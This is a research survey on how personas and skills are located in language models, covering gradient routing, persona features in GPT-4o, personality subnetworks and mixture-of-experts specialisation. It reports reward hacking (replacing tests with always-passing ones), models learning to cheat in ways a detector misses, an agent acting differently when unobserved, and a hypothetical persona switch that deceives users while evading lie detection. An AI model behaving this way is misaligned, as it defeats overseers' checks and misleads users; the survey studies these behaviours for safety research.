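Two experiments with gradient routing separated behaviours instead of subjects. In the earlier one, Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to move around a grid of 25 squares, one holding a diamond and another a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to diamonds, but they could see which object it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were under observation. The network had a gate and two experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the team saw which object the agent reached, only the expert for that object learned from the episode. In the other episodes, the whole network learned as usual.

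When the diamond expert ran alone after training, the agent headed for diamonds even when nobody could observe the result. Ordinary training with a penalty for observed ghosts produced an agent that avoided ghosts under observation and went to nearby ones otherwise. The two experts had thus learned to pursue different goals in the same surroundings, which makes them more like two personas than experts in physics and history are. Both needed the same underlying skill, finding a way across the grid, and nothing suggests that either was better at it.

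Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with finished language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by replacing a test of its program with one that always passes. They froze the original model and added two small sets of neurons to each layer. When an imperfect detector caught the model cheating, only one of the sets learned from the attempt, and the team deleted that set at the end. In a model of 8 billion parameters, cheating fell from as much as 38% of attempts to almost none, and the model kept its improvement at the actual task. The detector could recognise only one of three ways to cheat, but the other two did not emerge either. When the team instead penalised the cheating that the detector caught, the model learned to cheat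 in a way that the detector missed.

None of these works separated speakers. DEMix has one expert for all of Reddit, whoever wrote the comment, and the clustered models assign every character in a novel to the same group. EMO's pools also cover whole documents, so a villain and a detective in the same story have to share one. Cloud and colleagues did set masks for individual tokens in their language-model experiments, which would be fine enough to separate two characters in a dialogue. But they chose each mask by the token alone, so "virus" got the same mask no matter who said it. They think some problems may need masks that depend on the whole sequence, and they say that finding practical ways to choose what to route is an open problem.

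## How personas came to be located inside models, 2023 to 2026

While some researchers built models with separable parts, others asked where personas were located in ordinary models. The discussion began in 2023 as a forum argument about metaphors. By 2026 there were experiments, but their results seemed to conflict. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a villainous persona looked like a direction in the hidden state, whereas a study of three open models described personas as subsets of the parameters.

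### The 2023 argument about masks

In early 2023 people often drew language models as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a smiling mask. The mask stood for the friendly chatbot and the monster for whatever produced it. That March, in *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, the blogger Robert_AIZI saw no evidence of a single true identity under the mask and proposed that a model is "a giant pile of masks", some good and some bad, none of them the real one.

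The post argues that such a pile could still be superhuman. One mask might be brilliant by itself, or the model might switch to the best mask for each job or blend them. Suppose a scientist would answer a question with A or B, a doctor with A or C, and a poet with A or D. If the three masks are equally likely and each gives its two answers equal probability, the blend gives A a probability of 1/2 and the other answers 1/6 each. Li and colleagues used the same weighted average in Branch-Train-Merge, but with separately trained models instead of masks.

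Switching between masks suggests that skills belong to particular masks, and one commenter asked whether the claim was that a model is internally a mixture of experts, with non-overlapping sub-networks for its different roles. The blogger didn't commit to any one explanation but thought the comparison was partly right. The mixture would cover every process that could have written the text, so many that they form a continuum, and the sub-networks would overlap so much as to be "hopelessly superimposed". The commenter didn't believe in separate sub-networks either, and expected a model to have basic strategies for producing text that many identities use. They more or less agreed to compare the model to a hydra, whose body does much of the thinking while its heads control access to the body. The skills would then be in the body and belong to no particular persona, but a persona could lack a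 skill if its head had no access to that skill.

Most of the thread was about whether the body has goals. Those who defended the shoggoth said it was meant to be the process that predicts the next token, not another character. One of them compared it to an agent whose goal is to move little balls according to the laws of physics. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a would-be conqueror or a lover of chocolate ice cream, and neither would share the agent's goal. Another commenter argued that a process able to simulate a character must be at least as capable as that character, so a strong enough model would have a mind of its own that could puppet its characters. The blogger replied that physics produces intelligent humans without being intelligent. The commenter answered that physics is wasteful, while a model with limited resources has to choose what to simulate in detail, but conceded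 that the evidence was not decisive.

A less noticed comment bears more directly on parameters. Its writer expected a trained model to contain stereotypes in various places, along with a general algorithm that combines them into whatever character the text requires. If that is right, the model builds characters on demand instead of storing them, so a villain that a user has just invented has no sub-network of its own, though the stereotypes it is built from might.

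### What might lie behind the assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stated these ideas more carefully in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, but they survey the evidence and compare several views of what else might be at work. These views concern where an AI system's goals come from, so their implications for skills have to be inferred.

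On the masked-shoggoth view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. All skills then belong to the model. The Assistant might show fewer skills than the model has, but only because the model is withholding them. The Assistant doesn't lack those skills, since the model could use them in the Assistant's voice at any time.

The operating-system view, at the other extreme, treats the model as a neutral simulation engine in which only the simulated characters have goals. Marks and colleagues suggest imagining "persona submodules" that contain the logic for simulating characters, but they don't claim that each character has its own. They also describe persona simulation as a "meta-agency" that a model can repurpose for different goals and beliefs, which sounds more like one shared mechanism with many settings. If so, a villain could use whatever the assistant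 can, except where the simulation makes the character ignorant.

Two further views are that a hidden persona might be playing the Assistant, and that the model might be writing a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupted. An actor can hide skills from the audience, and a character who turns bad halfway through a story would normally keep its earlier skills, so neither view gives a reason to expect separate machinery.

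The router view, in which training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks, leaves the most room for a persona that lacks a capability. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. The developer trains the model to answer well in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, whenever they come up. In the second case, the model deceives the user although no persona is lying, so a detector for the internal signs of lying would presumably find nothing. Bob exactly fits the definition of lacking a capability, but he is hypothetical.

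The router in this story is a hypothetical mechanism that selects a character, perhaps once per reply, and it could just as well arise in a dense model. It has little in common with the routers in the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which make 48 selections for every token. Those selections could change at each word while Alice keeps talking, and most of them could stay the same when the model switches from Alice to Bob.

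Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which view is right, but one of their experiments counts against a clean partition between voices. They wrote a user's message that offers the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. One task was a harmless probability problem, and the other was a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, the same model before its assistant training typically gave both results about equal probability. The unfinished sentence belonged to the user, so the training had changed what the model writes in another speaker's voice. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other personas. The experiment concerns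 preferences, and skills might behave differently.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-known attempt to find a persona inside a model started from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per subject. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and the team wanted to find out what had changed inside them.

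They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature or latent, and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. For any one token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million of these directions from GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on a sample of the model's pre-training text.

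The search narrowed these down in stages. The team ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They took 1,000 candidates from this ranking and steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state of every token at that layer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, d$$

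Finally they kept the ten features that changed misalignment most while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The most powerful was number 10 in the ranking, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving the model a new persona. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it reduced the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test, with the same limit on incoherence, to smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

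The toxic feature's activity also varies by degree. It was already higher when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The misalignment was also easy to undo. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after 35 small training steps on secure code, and 0.5% of the time after training on correct health advice instead. Wang and colleagues think the model learned villainous characters from its pre-training text and that fine-tuning made one of them more active. It seems unlikely that fine-tuning had built a new character that so little training could then remove.

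### Why a direction is a setting

A direction is too small to be a persona's computational machinery. In a model of OLMoE's size, it is a list of 2,048 numbers, while the whole model has 6.9 billion parameters, so the direction can't contain knowledge of chemistry. Any skill the villain persona shows must come from parameters the model has whether or not anyone adds the direction.

What the direction does is shift how those parameters respond. Take a neuron in the next feed-forward network that computes $u \cdot h + b$ and is active when the result is positive. (This leaves out normalisation.) With steering, it computes

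$$u \cdot (h + \alpha d) + b \;=\; u \cdot h + (b + \alpha\, u \cdot d)$$

which is the same as moving the neuron's threshold by a fixed amount. The weights $u$ are the same for every persona. A neuron whose weights are at right angles to $d$ doesn't notice the persona at all, and others become somewhat easier or harder to activate.

This doesn't exclude separate machinery later in the model. If some neurons reached their threshold only with the toxic feature turned up, they would serve the villain alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, the direction could also send the villain's tokens to different experts, with $\alpha d$ as the persona term $p$ in the first section's routing condition. The GPT-4o result shows that a small change in a shared vector is enough to switch personas, but not which parameters respond, because the team measured only the hidden state at one layer and the model's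 answers.

They also measured misbehaviour and not ability. One detail hints that the villain keeps what the model knows, since raising the toxic feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. (Raising the satire feature did produce factual errors, but a satirist who gets things wrong on purpose hasn't lost the facts.)

The method would also probably miss any directions that appeared only during fine-tuning, because the autoencoder learned its directions from pre-training text. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about the field in general, that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret. They cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model, so the method may miss few directions.

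### Subnetworks for personality types

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the parameters themselves. They deleted a large share of the weights in dense models (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) without retraining, and found that the remaining weights could express a chosen personality.

Their method comes from pruning, which compresses a network by removing its least useful weights. They run a small sample of text in the persona's style through the model, 128 sentences in the standard set-up, and record the average size $A_j$ of each input $j$ to a layer. The weight from input $j$ to output $i$ then gets the score

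$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\, A_j$$

For each output, a mask keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the others to zero. A weight's score is its size multiplied by its average input. Suppose an output has four weights of sizes 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the mask keeps half of them. If one persona's text gives average inputs of 1, 4, 2 and 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, so the mask keeps the first two weights. If another persona's text gives 1, 1, 6 and 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so the mask keeps the first and third. Only the inputs depend on the persona, so a very large weight stays in almost every mask.

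For opposed personas, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, an additional contrastive step favours weights whose inputs differ between the two and excludes from the second mask every weight already in the first. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on three sets of questions about AI behaviour.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Identifying hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
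| Instructions in the prompt | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 52.5% | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Mask | 57.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Mask with the contrastive step | 58.5% | 69.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

The masks beat prompting in every case, and the other two models show similar gains. But the paper describes the questions as binary, so guessing should give about 50%. The 58.5% on power-seeking is therefore a fairly weak persona effect, and prompting is an oddly weak baseline.

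The masks also did better at choosing lines for characters from five scripts, with gains on *Friends* from 18% to at least 46% in Llama-3-8B. (The prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimals on all five scripts. One set may be a copying error, so the exact gains are doubtful.)

In the most detailed experiments, the team tried to produce each of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which they acknowledge are not a validated psychological measure. With 60% of the weights removed, the better of two scoring methods succeeded for 12 of the 16 types.

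### How far the masks overlap

Masks for opposite types were nearly the same. With 60% of the weights removed, the introvert and extravert masks differed by 1.34% on average, and the judging and perceiving masks by 0.76%. If these percentages count all the weights the method could remove, the introvert mask in Llama-2-13B keeps about five billion weights, about 85 million of which the extravert mask removes. That is a small share, but 85 million weights could still store information.

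Ye and colleagues report the Jaccard overlap between the power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.40 with the basic method, 0.24 with the other scoring method, and 0.16 to 0.18 with the contrastive step. The overlap between the introvert and extravert masks would be about 0.97, so two similar personas apparently share far fewer weights than two opposite ones. Ye and colleagues don't explain why.

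A chance level helps in reading these numbers. Two random masks that each keep a fraction $f$ of the weights have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{f^2}{2f - f^2} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

or 0.25 if $f$ is 40%. An overlap of 0.24 would then be what two random masks give, and the lower figures follow from a step that the team designed to push masks apart. The amount of overlap seems to depend at least as much on the procedure as on the personas, so a low figure isn't evidence that the model itself keeps them apart.

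### Whether a persona owns what its mask keeps

A mask that brings out a persona mostly keeps things that every persona needs. Ye and colleagues tested masked versions of Llama-3-8B on MMLU, where the score fell only from 37.8% to 36.9% or 36.2%. They present this as good news for the method, and it is, but it also means that the introvert's subnetwork contains most of the model's general knowledge. The introvert can't own that knowledge if the extravert's mask keeps it too. (The unmasked score is low for a four-option test, so even the larger drop of 1.6 points is an eighth of the model's margin over guessing.)

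Ye and colleagues' causal experiment shows that a persona depended on the absence of the weights its mask removed. Unmasked, Llama-3-8B answers personality questions like an ENFJ, an outgoing and orderly type. The researchers applied the mask for INFP, a reserved and spontaneous type, and then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little, but restoring one feed-forward matrix in an early layer moved the score for spontaneous against orderly answers from 15–4 to 6–13. They take this as evidence that they have found the pathways that implement the INFP persona, but they restored only weights that the mask had removed and did not test the ones it kept.

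Pruning itself may also cause much of the change in hidden states, whatever the persona. In Llama-2-13B, the hidden states under the masks for INFJ and INFP had a cosine similarity of 0.97 at layer 25, but each had a similarity of only 0.44 to those of the unmasked model. INFJ and INFP are closely related types, but the masks for ISTJ and ESTJ, which differ in introversion, also had a similarity of 0.96. A mask built from ordinary text with no particular persona would show how much of the change comes from deleting 60% of the weights.

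To test ownership, an experimenter would start with the whole model, remove only the weights that are in the introvert's mask but not the extravert's, and calculate the difference of differences $D$ for some skill. The skill would have to be an ability, not a disposition such as choosing reserved answers in a questionnaire, because a persona could own its dispositions in this sense while sharing every ability with the assistant.

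The masks suggest looking in the feed-forward networks. They differed slightly more there than in attention (1.44% against 1.28% for introverts and extraverts), and restoring most attention matrices had a negligible effect. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward networks into experts, and the architecture fixes the boundaries between them before anyone chooses a persona to look for.

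## What experts respond to when measured more finely

The boundaries between experts may not match distinctions a person would recognise. In 2026 several teams examined what experts had come to do and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. One team described experts as specialists in narrow tasks, another called expert specialisation a myth, and a third argued that a typical expert handles many unrelated subjects. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things: single neurons, the text on which an expert has its largest effect, everything the router sends to an expert, or the path a token takes through the layers. A persona could affect any one of these without visibly affecting the others.

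### Neurons and narrow tasks

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because their neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens that fit the concept and tokens that didn't. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on those neurons alone. If a probe works with a single neuron, that neuron must track the concept closely.

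Probes that read a single neuron were often nearly perfect on experts but did much worse on dense models. The gap narrowed as probes read more neurons. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

The procedure gave experts some advantages, though. The team reported the best probe in the model for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only one feed-forward network per layer. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens routed to that expert, which the router had already partly sorted. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge this second advantage.

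They then examined whole experts rather than individual neurons. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the hidden state most, and asked a language model to describe in one sentence what the expert does. A second language model used that description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. One expert in OLMoE deals with chemical suffixes, another closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. An expert in one of OLMoE's last layers completes the rules of role-playing games, for example by expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction". It handles terms from the rulebook rather than any character's lines, so it doesn't look like a persona's expert.

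Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, and that earlier researchers who looked for either broad subjects or single tokens were partly wrong. To check their descriptions of the experts, they took 30 of OLMoE's experts and had a language model write 20 test sentences for each, using only the expert's description. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected that expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, while a random choice of 8 out of 64 would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The descriptions do seem to predict when an expert runs, but the test is much weaker evidence about what the expert contributes once it is running.

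### Everything the router sends to an expert

The passages on which an expert has its largest effect may be a small and unusual share of those it processes. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a harder test, with 15 passages in which the router chose the expert at least once and 85 in which it never did. On this test, descriptions made by the method of Herbst and colleagues averaged an F1 of only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

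The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the mix of examples. If a fraction $q$ of the examples are positive, a scorer that always answers "active" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Labeling every example positive gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.26 when 15% are, so a score of 0.8 on the balanced test is less impressive than it looks. Lasy and colleagues also point out that their scorer required a closer match to the context.

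They explain the low scores by distinguishing two hypotheses. Text contains far more narrow subjects, which they call micro-domains, than any layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related. Anatomy, diseases and surgery might share one expert, which a reader could call the medical expert. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated.

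Mixing unrelated subjects in one expert could have advantages, because subjects that rarely occur together can share neurons without much interference, while related subjects would often need the same neurons at the same time. Load balancing over small batches also encourages this mixing, because it spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts.

To distinguish between the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, like the one that revealed the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics. The researchers then counted how many topics each expert's 20 features covered. Under the domain hypothesis the count would be one, while for a complete mixture it would be close to 20.

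The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. If features fell into 50 equally large topics at random, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The experts are therefore about a third of the way from a random mixture to a single topic. The domain hypothesis need not mean exactly one topic per expert, since a medical expert might reasonably cover three or four of the 50, but 11 is far more than that. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. With descriptions built from these features, the team raised the F1 on its own test to 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, which leaves much of the routing unexplained.

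Having more experts per layer might make each one more specialized. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built a small model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back. Judging by the ten words each expert promoted most, about 15% had one clear subject, such as words for before and after, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. Some of the clear ones had a distinct effect on the model's output. For example, blocking a single geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23% on prompts where they were likely, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Narrow experts can therefore exist, but most experts were mixed even in this model, which was designed to have narrow ones.

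### Routing as a consequence of geometry

Wang and colleagues, in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, ask what causes specialisation. Their argument builds on the point from the first section that a linear router must give similar scores to similar hidden states. The simplest limit on the difference in scores is the distance between two hidden states, $h_1$ and $h_2$, multiplied by the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. That is too loose to be useful, because $W$ may stretch most in directions along which real hidden states hardly vary. Wang and colleagues therefore use a projection $\Pi$ that keeps only the main directions of variation:

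$$\|W h_1 - W h_2\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\;\|\Pi(h_1 - h_2)\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)(h_1-h_2)\|$$

The last term is small if $\Pi$ captures most of the variation.

In the middle layer of all five models tested, tokens with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. The test compared all pairs of tokens in 16 passages from the web. Whole passages of ordinary and mathematical text showed the same relationship, based on their average hidden states. On this account, specialisation follows from how the model arranges its hidden states, and the router has no separate representation of subjects.

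This doesn't contradict the finding that some experts do narrow tasks, because tokens that need the same task may well lie close together.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the effect of a speaker. They ran solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the expert activity, then measured the Jaccard overlap between pairs of these sets. The overlap was about 60% when two writers solved the same problem, roughly the same as when one writer solved two different problems. It was much higher when one writer attempted the same problem repeatedly. The writer therefore affected which experts were used about as much as the problem did. But the writers also differed in wording and format, so the result doesn't isolate anything like a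 persona.

Measurements taken only while a model reads its prompt can miss differences in routing. In Ling-mini, pairs of requests that differed in subject, style or language used nearly the same experts during the prompt, but some pairs diverged sharply as the model wrote its answers. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used exactly the same experts until the model began to answer. An experiment on personas should therefore record routing while the model writes its reply.

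Wang and colleagues also show how load balancing could make a router insensitive to something that a whole text has in common. Write each token's hidden state as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the same for every token in the batch and $\xi_t$ varies. If $W\mu$ were larger for some experts than for others, it would push every token towards those experts and make the load uneven. Balancing therefore favours a router with

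$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot\mu \approx 0 \quad \text{for all experts } i \text{ and } j$$

so that $\mu$ raises all scores equally and doesn't affect which experts run. (Their proof covers a simplified penalty and small scores, and they expect only a partial effect in practice.) They found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with the auxiliary loss, but not in two models trained without it.

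A persona fits the description of $\mu$ whenever one character speaks throughout the text over which training balances the load. Balancing would then train the router to ignore the persona, even if it were prominent in the hidden state. If that text mixes many speakers, the persona becomes part of $\xi_t$, and the pressure to ignore it largely disappears.

### What the router can read, and where paths lead

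Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separate the part of the hidden state that can affect routing from the part that can't. (This is a different team from the one that made the personality masks.) Any component of $h$ at right angles to every row of $W$ leaves every score unchanged. They therefore write

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

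where $h_{\text{vis}}$ is the projection of $h$ onto the space spanned by the rows. Suppose a layer has two experts with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a token's hidden state is (3, 2, 5). The visible part is (3, 2, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −5 cannot change the routing in this layer, but the chosen experts still receive all three numbers and may produce a completely different output.

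The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. That is 32 out of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b, 64 out of 2,048 in OLMoE, and 128 out of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If a persona's direction were random, only about 1%, 3% and 6% of its squared length would be visible to the router. Real directions aren't random, and the team found that router weights tend to be largest on dimensions where the hidden state is large, so a strong persona signal might be more visible than these figures suggest.

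The team trained probes on each part in six models. Language, token identity and position in the text were mostly in the blind part, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. Some of the difference is probably due to size, since a probe given 64 dimensions will usually find less than one given nearly 2,000. A random subspace of the same size would make a fairer comparison.

The visible part also changes greatly from one layer to the next. It predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. Information about a persona that cannot influence one router may therefore influence the next, because that router has different rows and the experts in between have changed the hidden state.

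This led Ye and colleagues to study expert paths. They followed about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, recording the top expert in each layer. Tokens that followed exactly the same path had related meanings, often across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two of its Chinese equivalents, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for "fat". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or declared a type in code.

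With 32 experts and nine layers there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so two tokens that share one must have very similar visible states in every layer and would be expected to have something in common. In a more informative test, the team sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the visible part, the blind part or the full hidden state, and grouped the tokens that stayed together across all nine layers. An automatic judge rated nearly all the groups as coherent. But ten tokens from a group included an average of 1.1 distinct tokens when the clustering used the blind part, 1.4 when it used the full hidden state and 4.3 when it used the visible part. The blind part mostly grouped repetitions of one word, while the visible part grouped different words with a similar function.

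A single expert can therefore serve unrelated subjects, while a sequence of experts, or path, identifies a subject fairly precisely. Similarly, a postcode can pick out a street although each of its characters appears in thousands of other postcodes. If only a villain's tokens followed a particular path, that path would identify the villain, but every expert along it could still belong to millions of other paths.

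### Different neurons in the same expert

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* returns to neurons but compares them across all the experts in a layer. Its importance score for neuron $i$ on a set of text $D$ is

$$I_i(D) = \|v_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left(g_t\, a_{i,t}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $g_t$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron contributes to the expert's output. A neuron scores highly if it often adds a large vector to the hidden state.

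The researchers ran six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with the 6.25% expected for random sets. The 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held 42% to 74% of all the selected neurons, depending on the model. Those experts also held neurons for other subjects, and the router tended to send them text from the subjects over-represented among their neurons.

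This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Each subject has a fairly stable set of neurons, concentrated in experts that it uses more than other subjects do. But the experts are mixed, so counting which ones run identifies the subject only roughly. The paper also reports that most of the gap between 15–24% and 58–74% remains when the comparison is limited to token types that all the subjects share, so vocabulary can't explain most of it. Shared tokens do account for some of the overlap between subjects.

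Routing alone can't explain the differences between subjects either. On any one token, the router's weight multiplies the output of all an expert's neurons equally. If subjects differed only in how much they used each expert, the neurons inside an expert would keep the same order of importance for every subject. If an expert then supplied 100 neurons to the mathematics set and 60 to the medicine set, all 60 would be among the 100. The actual overlap between subjects was only 20% to 75% of what routing alone would produce, depending on the model and the size of the sets. Different subjects therefore use partly different neurons even within an expert they share.

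Format mattered as well as subject. For the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared about 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 67% between two samples of multiple-choice questions and 61% between two samples of free-form text. A character's manner of speaking might have a similar effect, though nobody tested that here.

How well a model works after neurons are deleted from its experts can depend heavily on the text used to choose which neurons to keep. The researchers removed half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, keeping those that scored highest on 11 kinds of text, and the model solved 4% of a set of short programming tasks. When they chose the neurons using only the five kinds that involve free-form text, a model of the same size solved 67%.

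They also followed neurons through training. As an earlier section described, routing in OLMoE hardly changed during fine-tuning. The importance of neurons changed a little more in the first stage, when the model learns from examples of good answers, and almost not at all in later stages. The correlation between neuron importance rankings before and after the first stage was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Some of the change from text predictor to assistant may therefore happen inside experts that keep receiving roughly the same tokens.

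### Language as an attribute of the speaker

Like a persona, the language of a text usually lasts for a whole reply. Language is much easier to study, because a translation changes it while keeping the content. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* compares how four models route passages in English with how they route the same passages translated into 12 languages.

The researchers averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens of a passage, which gives each expert $i$ a share $p_i$ in English and $q_i$ in the other language. They compared the shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

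$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two languages' shares are identical and 1 when they have no expert in common. If half of each language's weight goes to the same expert and the other half goes to an expert the other language doesn't use, the divergence is 0.5. The researchers also adjusted for routers spreading their weights more evenly in some layers than in others.

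In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for all the languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and much less in the middle. The other models showed this pattern less clearly. In OLMoE, which was trained on English, only French and Chinese clearly followed it. Languages in which a model performed well generally had middle-layer routing closer to English. Routing for medical and mathematical text differed most from general text in the middle layers, though this pattern was weaker.

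Interventions support the idea that languages share skills in the middle layers. The researchers identified middle-layer experts that ran unusually often on mathematical or medical text in English, then raised those experts' router scores when the model worked in other languages. Performance improved by 1% to 2%. Similar interventions in other layers only made performance worse.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* uses a test much like the ablation test from the first section. The researchers kept Qwen3-30B-A3B's router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in one group of layers at a time, and tested the model on school mathematics problems in that language.

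| Language of the problems | Nothing barred | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| Average of eight languages | 84.5% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 78.4% |

Barring Swahili's early experts lowered its score by 48 points and the scores of the other seven languages by an average of 1.6. The difference of differences $D$ is therefore about 46 points, a very large selective effect. But the model probably lost the ability to understand the question in Swahili. In a worked example with Chinese, barring the early experts made the model misunderstand the text, and barring the late ones made it mix languages in the answer. The model could still do the mathematics in English. It seems to have some machinery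 specific to reading and writing Swahili, but to use shared machinery for arithmetic.

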